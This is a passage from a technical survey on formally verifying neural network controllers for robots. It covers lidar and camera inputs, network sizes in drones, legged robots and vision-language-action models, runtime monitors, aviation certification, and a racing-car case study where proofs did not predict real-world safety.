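Another option is to treat the controller as a black box and ignore the network's weights, as *ROVER* (2025) does for a Turtlebot with 24 lidar distance readings. Network size is then no obstacle, but the result is evidence from observed behaviour rather than a proof.

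### Full scans, unknown maps, moving obstacles and memory

The lidar on the Stretch measures 1,080 distances per revolution, one every third of a degree. Corsi and colleagues reduce these to 11 by averaging about five beams around each chosen direction, so they use roughly 55 of the 540 beams that point forwards.

Verifying a network that receives all 540 readings would be difficult even if the network were small, because halving each input range just once gives 2^540 boxes. A box of independent ranges also contains scans that no ordinary room could produce. For example, every second beam might read 0.3 metres and the others 3 metres, which would require a fence of needles about 3.5 millimetres apart. If a verifier returns such a scan as a counterexample, an engineer has to decide whether it matters.

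Using fewer beams avoids most of these impossible scans but leaves wider gaps, as with the Turtlebot. Even with 11 beams, neighbouring beams are 31 centimetres apart one metre from the sensor. Dividing the scan into sectors instead and keeping the shortest distance in each catches thin obstacles but discards their exact direction.

Scan processing also affects what a proof covers. If a ray returns no valid reading, Corsi and colleagues' program records the maximum of 3 metres, so a surface that reflects no light back looks like free space. The program also averages the last three to five scans, taken at about ten per second. Suppose a person steps in front of the robot at 0.2 metres, after earlier scans measured 3 metres. A five-scan average is still 2.44 metres after the first new scan and takes another 0.4 seconds to reach the true distance. The simulated robot can travel 10 centimetres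 in that time at its top speed of 0.25 metres per second. The small network may obey every rule throughout, because the rules refer to the averaged distances.

Verifying properties over many steps also requires a map or assumptions about one. Amir and colleagues could allow every possible reading because their collision properties cover a single decision and the loops they check for keep the robot in one place. Once the robot moves forward, all its readings have to come from the same room. A verifier can assume a particular map, as in the AINNCS navigation benchmark, but then the proof is valid only for that map. It can also use extra variables to describe a family of maps. Ten round obstacles, each with two coordinates and a radius, would add 30 variables.

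Even on a known map, lidar readings can jump when the robot moves slightly. Suppose the robot's position is known to within a centimetre and a beam passes close to the edge of a cabinet half a metre away. The reading is 0.5 metres if the beam hits the cabinet, but it may be 3 metres if the beam just misses. Linear bounds must include all the values in between. Splitting the set of positions reduces the problem, but one piece will always contain the position where the beam crosses the edge.

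Engineers often write properties as ranges of readings, and these can be very narrow. In an example from *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025), a boat near a coast must not steer left when seven inputs lie in certain ranges. If each input can vary from 0 to 1, these ranges cover about one four-millionth of the possible combinations. The example is only an illustration, but it suggests that an engineer would need many such properties to describe every dangerous coastline.

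Moving obstacles add variables for their positions and velocities, as well as assumptions about their behaviour. A person who can walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere in an area of 28 square metres after two seconds. The property may also have to change, because no robot can guarantee that it never touches a person, who can walk into it while it is standing still. A more realistic property would require the robot to have stopped before any contact.

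A controller with memory passes numbers from one step to the next, so the verifier needs to know which values the memory can hold. He and colleagues' controller has a simple memory of this kind. One of its inputs is a risk budget, e, which changes at every step according to

next e = (e − c)/0.99,

where c is 1 if the robot is within half a metre of an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The POLAR checks kept e at its starting value. During a run, however, a positive budget grows by about 1% per step as long as c is 0, so after 90 steps it is about 2.5 times as large. Most of the checks therefore used a different input from the one the network received in the actual run, unless the budget started at zero.

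Amir and colleagues list controllers with memory, moving objects and several robots in the same space as future work.

### Boxes around pixel values

A small lidar reading means that something is close, but a pixel means little without the other pixels, which makes it hard to state the set of images that a camera can produce. There are about 10^308 possible images of 8 × 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey, and almost all of them look like random noise. To check a network that steers an aircraft along a runway, an engineer would have to specify which of these images look like a runway.

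The easiest way to define a set of images to verify is to take a real image and let every pixel vary independently by up to some amount ε. The resulting set is a box, which verifiers handle well. It models small amounts of sensor noise reasonably well, but it is a poor model of camera movement. For example, if a row of four pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white, turning the camera by one pixel changes the row to 0, 1, 1, 1. A box around the original row contains the new one only if ε = 1, but then it contains every possible row of four pixels.

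Changes in lighting cause the same difficulty. A cloud may darken the whole image by 20%, but a box that includes this change also includes images in which each pixel gets lighter or darker independently. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* gives skid marks on the runway as another change that pixel noise does not represent.

### A generative network in front of the controller

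The same paper proposes generating the images with a second network, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has two parts: a generator that turns a few numbers into an image, and a discriminator that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot identify as generated.

In the taxiing example, the generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two more numbers between −1 and 1, called latent variables. These stand for everything else that changes the image, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. The generated image goes straight into the controller, which estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A simple formula then sets the steering angle:

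steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs instead of 128. The cell-by-cell method from the first section then works as it does for controllers that receive exact state variables.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers had to simplify the images to make this work, reducing them from 200 × 360 colour pixels, or 216,000 numbers, to the 8 × 16 grey pixels that the controller receives. They also trained a generator with convolutional layers, which suit images, and then replaced it with a simpler ReLU network that imitates it, because most verifiers required a network of this kind.

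A proof obtained this way covers only the images that the generator can produce. The training set had 10,000 images from X-Plane 11, a flight simulator, all taken along 200 metres of one runway. The proof does not cover snow or another airport if the generator never produces such images.

The researchers measured part of this problem. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the most similar image that the generator could produce. A large distance between the two images means the generator has missed something. One of their candidate generators produced too little variety, a common failure in GAN training. Such a generator makes verification easier because the controller has to handle fewer images, so a successful proof may be a sign of a bad generator. The measure compares the generator only with training images, so it cannot detect conditions missing from the training set.

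A generator can also produce too wide a range of images. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that GAN training encourages variety, while verification requires a tight set of realistic images. Some combinations of latent variables may produce images that no camera would record, and these can make the proof fail.

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks use this idea. LinearizeNN compares the taxiing network with a linear function. If their outputs are close enough in a small region, a closed-loop verifier can replace the network there with the linear function plus a small error. The leading tools solved every instance in 2026, but a proof about a whole taxiing run would need such a result for every region the aircraft can pass through.

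In the cGAN benchmark, a generator draws a road scene for a given distance, and a second part of the network estimates the distance from the image. A counterexample consists of a distance and four latent values, which do not show which part of the network is at fault. Someone has to look at the image to tell whether the estimate is wrong for a realistic image or the generator drew an unrealistic one.

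### Geometric camera models and MetaRoom

A geometric model calculates the image from the shapes of the objects and the position of the camera. In the simplest version, the pinhole camera, a point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears

u = fX/Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f depends on the lens and the resolution. The variables now have a physical meaning, and the model needs no training images.

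*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) builds a network whose weights come from such formulas, for cameras that must work out their position relative to a flat object of known appearance, such as a printed marker. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits a scene into parts, such as a cart, a pole and the background, calculates how each part moves in the image, and recombines the parts to get linear lower and upper bounds for each pixel.

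These models require someone to know the scene, which is realistic for runway markings or a printed marker but much harder for a cluttered kitchen or a forest path. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* likewise notes that geometric bounds work well for landing on a runway or keeping to a lane, but work poorly in unstructured surroundings. Shadows, reflections and dirt on the lens change an image without changing the geometry.

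A proof can also cover only an extremely small camera movement, as in the MetaRoom benchmark. Its properties require a network's answer to stay the same when the camera moves slightly. The images have about 1,800 colour pixels, which makes the task seem much more realistic than verifying a controller with nine inputs, and the leading tools solved nearly every instance.

The camera movements in MetaRoom are only about 0.01 millimetres. A robot that drives at 1 metre per second and takes 30 images per second moves about 33 millimetres between images, more than 3,000 times as far.

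A camera with 56 pixels across a 90° field of view has f = 28 in the pinhole formula. If it moves sideways by Δ metres, an object 2 metres away shifts by 28Δ/2 pixels in the image. When the shift is smaller than a pixel, a pixel on the border between black and white changes by about that fraction of its full range. The movement of 0.00001 metres in MetaRoom shifts the object by 0.00014 pixels, so the pixels hardly change and most neurons probably stay stable. If a robot moves 0.033 metres between two images, the object shifts by nearly half a pixel, and the pixels along every sharp edge can change by almost half their range.

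Small proofs can in principle be combined into a large one. If each proof covers 0.00001 metres in either direction, it spans 0.00002 metres, so a 1-metre path needs 50,000 proofs. At 3.5 minutes each, MetaRoom's average time limit, they would take about four months on one machine. Many proofs finish sooner, but a straight path is also the easiest case. Covering every position in a square metre would take 2.5 billion proofs, even if the camera never turned or tilted.

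α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to six of the 100 MetaRoom properties. At the same rate, about 3,000 of the 50,000 properties along the path would be false, so their proofs would fail. A false property need not make the robot unsafe, since briefly mistaking a chair for a table may not matter. To find out whether it matters, a verifier would have to model the robot's reaction, but MetaRoom has no controller or equations of motion.

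### Closed-loop proofs with a camera

The taxiing study includes the aircraft's motion. It proves that a simulated Cessna 208B rolling at 5 metres per second stays on the runway and approaches the centre within a few seconds, for all images the generator can produce. The proof that it stays on the runway has no time limit, because it rules out every path through the cells that leads off the runway. The joined network has about 203,000 parameters, far more than any controller in AINNCS, but the image has only 128 pixels.

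*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* tries to reduce the errors that build up over repeated steps. It treats the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as a single network, so the verifier can track how the image depends on the aircraft's position. It also joins several time steps into one calculation. This gives tighter bounds, but the network grows with every added step.

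The same study introduced an emergency braking task, in which a car has to react to camera images. In the greyscale version, the study's method could not classify 38% of the possible states as safe or unsafe. It gave no result for the colour version.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled the remaining 38% with the same generator. They first simulated many runs to find unsafe states quickly, then computed bounds for the rest. Where the bounds were too loose, they split the problem, joined several steps together, or worked backwards from the unsafe states. For the colour version, they replaced the generator with one of their own and settled over 80% of the states. A region counts as settled if it is proved safe or if a simulated run from it ends in a collision, so a settled region is not necessarily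 safe.

Their generator, which they call a world model, uses latent variables with a physical meaning, such as the lighting. The car's state determines the basic image h, and the latent variables z adjust it according to

adjusted image = (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions. Lighting can thus make the image brighter or darker but cannot move the obstacle. The verifier can also check a stated range of conditions, whereas a range of values for a GAN's latent variables has no clear meaning.

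This world model reproduced images outside its training set more accurately than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters, and it took less than a minute to train on one high-end GPU. A smaller generator can therefore be both easier to verify and more realistic. But the training images came from a simulator, and the comparison with GANs does not bound the remaining error. The proof also does not cover conditions that the latent variables leave out, which might include rain or a dirty lens.

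The verification also lets the latent variables change freely at every step, so a scene can go from bright to dark and back within three images. Many of the sequences this allows would never occur on a road. If the car is safe for every allowed sequence, it is safe for the realistic ones too, but a proof may fail because of a sequence that no camera would record.

Closed-loop results with geometric models are still limited to simple scenes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* tests its method on simulated CartPole, single-pendulum and double-pendulum tasks. Each scene consists of a few rigid shapes whose exact geometry the simulator can supply.

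## Which neural networks do safety-critical robots run?

Some racing drones run control networks as small as those in the verification benchmarks. Networks that balance walking robots are roughly 15 to 3,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, and models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements can have billions of parameters. Even when a robot's network is the same size as a benchmark network, it may run far more often.

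### Racing drones

In April 2025, a drone running software from TU Delft beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone's controller, a feedforward network with three layers of 64 neurons that takes 24 inputs and directly outputs commands for the four motors. These layer sizes give 10,180 parameters, compared with 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network and about 9,300 for the quadrotor controller in AINNCS, which also has three layers of 64 neurons.

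The benchmark quadrotor network computes 10 commands per second, while the racing network computes 500. At that rate, the benchmark's 50 control steps would cover a tenth of a second of the race, in which the drone flies 2.8 metres at its top speed. The drone's fastest run took 16.56 seconds, or about 8,300 control steps.

An earlier system called Swift was the first to race at the level of human champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) reports that Swift's control network has two layers of 128 neurons and 21,124 parameters. Its 31 inputs are 15 numbers for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and the four commands from the previous step. The network outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates, which a conventional controller converts into motor commands. The newer drone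 has no such controller between the network and the motors.

Drones have long used small networks. *HyperPPO* (2023) lists earlier quadrotor controllers, most of which have two layers of 64 to 250 neurons. The one in *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) takes up 12 KB and runs about 730 times per second on a small microcontroller. The developers of the Turtlebot controllers kept their networks small partly for the sake of verification, but limited computing power and the need for fast reactions are sufficient reasons to use small networks on drones.

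Future robots may not have a separate small control network for a verifier to check. Bahnam and colleagues suggest training one network for both vision and control, and *SkyDreamer* (2025) already trains a racing controller end to end from camera images.

### Walking robots

Networks for walking robots are larger, partly because these robots have more joints. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trains a controller for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The network takes 96 numbers from each of the last five control steps, 480 in total, describing the body, the joints, the commanded velocity and the previous action. These pass through a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer and then two ordinary layers. Based on the layer sizes, the network has about 860,000 parameters.

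A closed-loop verifier would have to bound the LSTM's 512 memory values as well as the robot's state. The memory may be unnecessary in this case, because a feedforward network achieved the same energy savings.

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) tests a feedforward controller on a real four-legged Unitree Go1. The controller has layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, or about 190,000 parameters if it takes around 50 inputs. The researchers trained it to issue 50 commands per second but ran it at 100 because the robot moved better. A closed-loop proof for 50 commands per second would not cover the robot running at 100.

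Companies that build humanoids use networks of similar size or larger. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes an LSTM with fewer than a million parameters for its robot Digit, but does not state the network's input size or control rate. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a ten-million-parameter network, System 0, that runs 1,000 times per second. At that rate, it would have run about 240,000 times in a four-minute demonstration with a dishwasher. Figure says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for balance and coordination.

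Larger networks can also work better. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to make the G1 imitate human movements. In simulation, increasing the size from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters reduced failures on unfamiliar movements from 2% to 0.4%. A real G1 then completed 123 of 124 movements. Results like these give developers a reason to build larger networks, which are harder to verify.

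Verification also gets harder whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground, because the equations of motion change abruptly. A robot with four feet has up to 2^4 = 16 combinations of feet on and off the ground. If the exact landing time is uncertain, the verifier must cover several of these combinations at once, much as it does with unstable neurons. None of the 12 AINNCS benchmarks includes walking.

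Some walking robots with learned controllers are already in commercial service. ANYbotics uses a learned controller on its four-legged inspection robot ANYmal, and 200 of these robots are in use, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's article *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum*. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Spot*, Boston Dynamics combined a learned network with model predictive control in release 4.0 of the software for its four-legged robot Spot. Model predictive control repeatedly plans the next movements from equations of motion. Research controllers for the same robots can behave very differently from the commercial ones. With the controller in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), Spot runs at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times its top speed with the default controller.

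### Networks that detect gates, aircraft and obstacles

Both racing drones use a second network to find the gates in camera images. Other software then works out the drone's position from the gates and from motion sensors, and passes it to the small control network.

Swift's gate detector takes 40 milliseconds to process a greyscale image of 384 × 384 pixels, or 147,456 inputs. It is a convolutional network, which keeps the number of weights low by applying the same small filters at every position in the image. The half that analyses the image has about 35,000 weights if each of its six levels applies one set of filters, and the other half adds more. But the first level alone computes eight values for every pixel, which makes about 1.2 million neurons, nearly 4,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has.

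Camera networks don't always have many more parameters than control networks, but they have far more inputs and neurons. The closest benchmark in input size is VGGNet16, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, whereas nearly every pixel can change when a drone turns.

The networks that detect gates for racing drones are probably among the smaller vision networks that robots use, because the gates have a known shape and the drone has a map of their positions. A network that drives a car has to recognise pedestrians, vehicles and road signs in unfamiliar places.

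An example from aviation is Daedalean's traffic detection system, which looks for other aircraft. Aviation Today (2021) describes it as a set of cameras and a convolutional network, with further software before and after the network and a filter that tracks detected objects over time. The system's output depends on all these parts, so a proof about the network alone would not show that the system detects an approaching aircraft.

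### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text and then train it further on robot data. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), π0.5, released in 2025, is still one of the most widely used VLAs. It combines the vision-language model PaliGemma with a smaller network that generates the movements. PaliGemma alone has about three billion parameters, roughly 300,000 times as many as the MonoRace controller.

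In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026), π0.5 controls a real robot arm. The network receives two 480 × 480 pixel images, about 1.4 million colour values in total, plus seven numbers for the joints and gripper. One evaluation takes about 92 milliseconds on a high-end GPU.

VLAs usually compute a chunk of several actions at once, and the robot carries them out one after another. This arm receives ten commands per second and executes eight from each chunk. The images are already 0.2 seconds old when the chunk begins and 0.9 seconds old when the eighth action starts. If someone puts a hand in front of the arm after the camera takes the images, the remaining actions in that chunk do not account for it.

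*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) measured a similar effect in simulation. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, executed eight actions per chunk, so slowing it from the usual 20 commands per second to five increased the time between images from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds. Acting on old images accounted for about 78% of its performance loss at the slower rate. Objects in this simulation move only when the robot moves them, so the test does not include the danger that arises when a person moves.

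Figure's robots run several networks at different speeds. In Helix 02, System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, System 1 computes joint positions 200 times per second, and System 0 keeps the robot balanced. Figure does not give the sizes of Systems 1 and 2. For the original Helix, *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* in the VIPS model catalogue, a second-hand source, lists about seven billion parameters for System 2 and 80 million for System 1. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rates for its dishwasher demonstration and did not say how many attempts it needed, so the demonstration is weak evidence of reliability.

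General-purpose language models can also control robots. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* used π0.5 for most tasks in a simulated household, but assigned 14 to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra because the agent could solve some that π0.5 could not. Such an agent can choose among learned skills or write its own control code. If it writes code, a verifier would have to handle programs that do not exist until the robot runs.

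### How the sizes compare

The table compares the networks with three benchmarks. "Calculated" numbers follow from the layer sizes, and "estimated" numbers also depend on an assumption. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Network | Use | Parameters | Inputs | Runs per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Benchmark | 13,000 | 5 | – | Previous advisory selects the network |
| AINNCS quadrotor | Benchmark | 9,300 (estimated) | 12 | 10 | None |
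| VGGNet16 | Benchmark | 138 million | 150,528 | – | None |
| MonoRace controller | Research | 10,180 (calculated) | 24 | 500 | None |
| Swift controller | Research | 21,124 (calculated) | 31 | – | Previous action |
| Swift gate detector | Research | At least 35,000 (estimated) | 147,456 | Up to 25 | None |
| Go1 controller | Research | 190,000 (estimated) | – | 100 | – |
| G1 walking controller | Simulation | 860,000 (calculated) | 480 | 50 | LSTM and last five steps |
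| Digit controller | Company demonstration | Under 1 million | – | – | LSTM |
| SONIC | Research | 1.2 to 42 million | – | – | – |
| Helix 02, System 0 | Company demonstration | 10 million | – | 1,000 | – |
| π0.5 on a robot arm | Research | Over 3 billion (estimated) | 1.4 million | 1.25 | – |
| Original Helix, System 2 | Company demonstration | 7 billion (second-hand) | – | 7 to 9 | – |

Racing drones run control networks as small as those in the benchmarks, but walking robots use controllers at least ten times larger. The table is better evidence about robots in research than about those in commercial service, because it doesn't include the sizes of the networks on Spot and ANYmal.

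Verifying the walking controllers involves both networks with many parameters, as in VNN-COMP, and the robot's motion, as in AINNCS. Even the smallest of these controllers has roughly 20 times as many parameters as the AINNCS quadrotor controller and runs ten times as often.

### How robots limit their reliance on the network

Developers rarely trust the network completely. The simplest protection is a program that limits the network's commands. In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, such a program caps the speed of each of the arm's joints at 2 radians per second, stops each joint 2° before the controller's limit, and keeps the tool above the table. An engineer can check this kind of program without analysing the network.

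The speed these limits allow can depend on how often the robot receives commands. *StairVLA* (2026) caps each movement of its robot arm at 5 centimetres per step, which allows 0.4 metres per second in a task with eight commands per second and 1 metre per second in a task with 20. At the higher speed, the arm has about six times as much kinetic energy. A second limit, 25° per second for each joint, does not depend on the command rate. If only one joint turns, this limit keeps a gripper 0.6 metres from that joint to about 0.26 metres per second.

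Speed limits do not prevent every kind of harm. A robot arm can slowly press a hand against a wall, so force needs its own limit. The arm can also spill hot water while staying within both limits.

A runtime monitor can go further by watching the robot's state and switching to a backup controller when necessary. The robot from the first section drives at a wall at up to 0.6 metres per second and needs 0.3 metres to stop. If a monitor measures the distance ten times per second, the robot can travel 0.06 metres between measurements, so the monitor has to trigger the brakes whenever the wall is within 0.36 metres. If the brakes and the distance sensor work as assumed, the robot never hits the wall, whatever its network outputs.

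This works because the robot is safe once it has stopped. A humanoid that freezes mid-step falls over, and a drone that switches off its motors falls to the ground. Their backup controllers have to keep the robot balanced or flying, which is much of the original problem. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) describes experiments with a real G1 that was kept attached to a gantry. Agility calls its LSTM an "always on" safety layer for Digit, so in this case the safety layer is itself a neural network.

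Formal verification of the network may therefore be most useful for drones and walking robots. Their control networks are relatively small, and no simple limit can make these robots safe. The vision-language-action (VLA) model that runs a slow tabletop arm is far too large for current closed-loop verification tools, but a limiter or monitor can still guarantee some important properties.

Monitors can also check for unreliable sensor data. A 2021 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on Daedalean's system covers runtime monitoring and out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether an input differs too much from the training data. Such a monitor needs a very low error rate, because at 30 images per second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per image produces 108 false alarms per hour.

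Tracking an object over several images reduces false alarms, but the reduction is hard to calculate. If a detector missed 1% of aircraft in each image and the errors were independent, it would miss an aircraft in five successive images only once in ten billion cases. But an aircraft in front of a bright cloud looks almost the same in all five images, so the detector may well miss it every time.

The MonoRace drone's flights show how much image corruption filtering can handle. Its software discards gate positions that do not fit the drone's predicted movement. The drone once completed the course even though interference had corrupted half its images. On another flight, with 75% of the images corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and crashed into the next.

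### What remains to be verified

If a monitor and a backup controller guarantee safety, the engineer has to verify them and their assumptions about braking, sensors and timing, instead of the network. The network still has to work well, because the robot can't do its job if the monitor stops it every few seconds.

If no such backup exists, the proof has to cover the network in the closed loop. For the racing drones, the most important errors may come from the position estimate. The controller that won the time trial in Abu Dhabi completed five of seven flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute both crashes to a motion sensor that had reached the limit of its range. After they changed the software to replace these readings with predictions, the drone completed all three remaining flights. A proof that the network flies safely whenever it receives the correct position would not have ruled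 out either crash.

Some safety properties cannot be stated in terms of the network's inputs. Swift lost ten races against human pilots, and four of those losses involved a collision with the opponent's drone. None of the network's 31 inputs contains the opponent's position, so a change in that position alone does not change the network's command. A verifier could prove that Swift avoids hitting the gates, but not that it avoids hitting other drones. The MonoRace drone had the same weakness and flew into another team's drone in a four-drone race.

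VLAs receive images of their surroundings, but nobody has precisely defined the property to verify. A rule such as "never knock over a full glass" would require a formal description of every image that contains a full glass. Engineers can specify precise limits on joint speeds and positions, so these limits are outside the network.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has the most direct link between certification and formal verification. In April 2023, EASA and the aerospace company Collins published a report, described in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, on using formal methods for learning assurance. Learning assurance is evidence that developers have trained a network properly and that it meets its requirements. The report addresses stability objectives, such as ensuring that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. Many VNN-COMP benchmarks test similar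 properties.

The project's practical example is a network that estimates a component's remaining useful life, or how long it can stay in service. The network helps with maintenance and does not steer the aircraft. Collins Aerospace (2023) presented formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for some certification objectives, so a proof is one possible way to satisfy a regulator but is not generally required.

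Collins has also developed a method for networks that approximate a known function with a few inputs. The method divides the input space into regions and uses a verifier to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one, according to a company presentation hosted by MathWorks. This suits a network like ACAS Xu, which replaced a table that gives the correct answer for every input. It would not work for a network that detects traffic in camera images, which has no such table and far too many inputs.

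On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general rules on trustworthy AI, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA says the proposal responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as independent of the technology and lists transparency, human oversight and safety throughout the system's lifetime among them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

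The aviation industry is also writing a standard for machine learning on aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still in development when Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* announced a talk on the subject for a 2026 conference. These documents apply to aviation, so they do not determine what a manufacturer of factory arms or humanoids has to prove.

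### Do deployed robots have published proofs?

Developers mostly rely on tests to show that their networks work. Kaufmann et al. and Bahnam et al. present simulations and real flights. Figure and Agility describe training in simulation and demonstrations on real robots, and neither company's description of its controller includes a formal proof. According to *Superior Robot Mobility*, ANYbotics tests a new controller on a physical robot before installing it on the rest of the fleet. Companies may have proofs that they have not published.

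The closest examples with real robots are the Jackal and Stretch experiments from the previous section, but both were research projects, and neither proved that the robot avoids collisions.

Even a published proof would cover only one version of a network. Bahnam and colleagues list six versions of their controller for a single competition, and ANYbotics distributes new versions to robots already in use. Developers have to run the verifier again after each update unless they prove that the update preserves the verified property.

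## Does a proof about the model hold for the robot and its software?

A proof about a model holds for the robot only if the model closely matches the robot's sensors, motion and arithmetic. The proof is useful only if the property it proves describes the real danger. In an experiment with a small racing car, controllers with a safety proof hit walls about as often as controllers without one, and the cause was faulty lidar readings. The same network can also produce different outputs on different computers, and the verifier may contain errors.

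### A racing car in a hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer an F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car, through hallways with 90° right turns. Ten times per second, the network received lidar distances and chose a steering angle of up to 15° in either direction. The throttle stayed constant, so the network could not brake.

The researchers modelled the motion with four state variables: the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ. With their measured constants and the steering angle δ, the equations are

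ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, v̇ = 1.633(2.4 − v), θ̇ = v tan(δ)/0.45.

The speed rises towards 2.4 metres per second. At that speed and with full steering, a 90° turn takes about 1.1 seconds, or 11 commands, so a few bad readings in a corner can matter. The model ignores sideways slip, partly because most verification tools could not handle the formula for it. Ivanov and colleagues found that ignoring slip made no significant difference to the predictions at low speed.

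A second model computes the lidar readings. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos φ. For a wall one metre away, turning the car by 1° changes the reading by 0.15 millimetres if the ray starts at φ = 0°, but by 27 centimetres if it starts at 75°. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow each case separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

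The property required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds from any starting point in a strip 20 centimetres wide. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, a tool that rewrites a network as differential equations so that a verifier for physical systems can analyse the network and the car together. They cut the strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and used smaller pieces if the proof failed.

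Verisig proved the property for seven of the 12 controllers that used 21 rays. It timed out on four others and crashed on one. For a controller with 41 rays, it finished 98 of 100 pieces of the problem, at an average of 3.3 hours each. It verified no controller with 61 rays, and the car's lidar has 1,081. Bounding the network took about 10% of the time and modeling the car's motion and lidar took the rest, so a faster network verifier would have cut the total by at most about 10%.

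### What the real car did

The researchers then ran each of the 12 controllers on the real car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modeled one. Each controller had ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. The table groups the runs by whether Verisig had proved the property for the controller. A run counts as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
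|---|---|---|
| 7 with a proof | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 without a proof | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that, with the surfaces covered, verification was "strongly correlated with safe performance". But controllers with and without a proof did equally well, so their results don't show that verified controllers are safer than unverified ones. The model seems to have been fairly accurate when the lidar worked, because most controllers trained on it got the real car around the corner.

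The crashes came from reflections. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the lidar reports free space where there is a wall. In the model, every ray returns the true distance, so the proofs do not apply to these runs and the crashes do not contradict them. Some rays failed even with the surfaces covered.

How hard a controller was to verify seems more informative about its performance in the hallway than whether the proof succeeded. Verisig verified five controllers using 0.5-centimetre pieces, and those controllers completed 45 of 50 runs in the unmodified hallway. Two others needed 0.2-centimetre pieces and completed only 2 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs smaller pieces may be more sensitive to small changes in its input. But the four controllers whose verification ran out of time completed 20 of 40 runs, which does not fit this explanation well. The training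 algorithm may matter more. The six controllers trained with the TD3 algorithm each completed nine of ten runs, while those trained with DDPG completed 22 of 60 in total.

A model can include such faults. When the researchers removed five random rays near the corner in simulation, four controllers stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car, the same four had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten runs. However, the researchers could not train a controller that coped with the faults. A proof would also have to cover every pattern of missing rays. There are 20,349 ways to choose five of the 21 rays, and the choice can change at every step.

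In later hardware tests, the Jackal robot used by He and colleagues still collided in some runs, although nearly all positions had passed their check. Corsi and colleagues' Stretch robot had no collisions when using its shield.

A model can also differ from a simulator before anyone builds a robot. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) modelled a car with a neural controller on a single-lane highway. They proved that it avoids the cars ahead and behind on a trip of any length, even if its brake force and reaction time vary. They also found that the written specification supplied with the task did not match the supplied simulator. After trying to fix this, they still found many counterexamples, which they attribute to problems in the training environment.

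### Searching backwards from a collision

Even with a perfect model, a proof does not rule out a danger that the property leaves out. Researchers had checked the ACAS Xu networks against the same ten open-loop properties for years before Bak and Tran looked for actual collisions by working backwards.

A small example shows how a backward search works. A robot drives towards a wall. Each second, its network outputs either "drive", which sets the speed to 2 metres per second, or "brake", which lowers the speed by 1 metre per second. The robot then moves at the new speed for one second. The network outputs "brake" whenever the wall is 2 metres away or less. All distances are whole metres.

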